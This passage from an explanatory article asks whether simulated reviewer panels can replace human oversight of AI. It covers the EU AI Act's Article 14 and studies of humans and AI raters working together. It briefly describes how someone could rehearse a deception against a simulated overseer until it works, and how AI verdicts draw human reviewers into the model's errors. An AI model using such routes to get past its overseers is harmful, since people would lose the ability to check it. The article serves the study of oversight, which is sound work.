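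Real reviewers can refuse to take part, resign or warn the public. If a simulated reviewer refuses, the company can simply delete the text. Even a perfect prediction that a reviewer would approve a release isn't that reviewer's approval, just as someone who knows their spouse would agree to sell the house still needs the spouse's signature.

A commenter on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argues that live human control is easier to manipulate than control built into the AI's own reasoning. Unlike a simulation, people can be bribed or worn down. But anyone with access to the model behind a simulation can rehearse a deception in private until it works. The same deception may then work on every copy of that model, and on other models that share its errors.

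### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other legal entity, so a simulated panel doesn't qualify, however closely it matches real people.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Under the amended timetable, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

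Article 14 covers oversight during use, so it doesn't require a human panel to approve the release. As far as this article goes, the company could rely on its simulated panel for that decision, provided people can oversee the system once employers start using it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that overseers must have five capabilities, starting with understanding what the system can and can't do. The employer must ensure they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

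The law is stricter for some biometric identification systems. According to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent natural persons have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law. Two copies of a simulated officer wouldn't count because they aren't natural persons, and their checks would hardly be separate.

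It is less clear how regulators will tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. Recchia's participants would probably have done well on a checklist, because they were human, had instructions and time, and could disagree with the AI.

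### Dividing the work between people and AI

A middle position is to let AI raters handle routine cases and give people the cases where they help most. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters marked as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

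The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people scored 71.3% and the AI only 60.5%. Having people rate those sentences and the AI rate the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people's advantage of about 11 points applied to only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new ones.

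The human raters then got help from the AI. Showing them its reasoning and verdicts made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Showing them only its search results and quotations from web pages helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a larger follow-up with this kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Later, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

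Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had less success on a wider range of tasks, including spotting lies and unsafe plans. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but on 12.7% of the items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

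The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. A human reviewer therefore added more than a second model did. This is a reason to doubt that a panel of simulated people could replace real people, even just for catching errors.

Shi and colleagues found it hard to predict when to trust the human answers over the AI's. They tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the two, mostly based on confidence. On average, even the best rule for each set-up did 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was better overall. Some of the 12.7% must be luck, since people who guess on a yes-or-no question are right half the time, and no rule can predict a lucky guess. The researchers also picked tasks that were difficult for models, so people would probably add less on ordinary ones.

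AI assistance could even remove the benefit of human review. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the result matches what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the AI's verdicts.

An AI's confidence is also the wrong basis for some of these choices. It can help people find likely errors, except those the AI makes confidently, but it can't show who ought to decide. The hiring company could let its simulated panel read all 5,000 decisions. Real recruiters and applicants would then review the decisions that split the panel, a random sample of the rest, and any new kind of case, however confident the panel was. A named manager with the power to delay the launch would make the final decision. Given how people responded to AI verdicts in these studies,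 the manager should read the evidence, including the dissenting reviewer's objection, before seeing the 11-to-1 vote.
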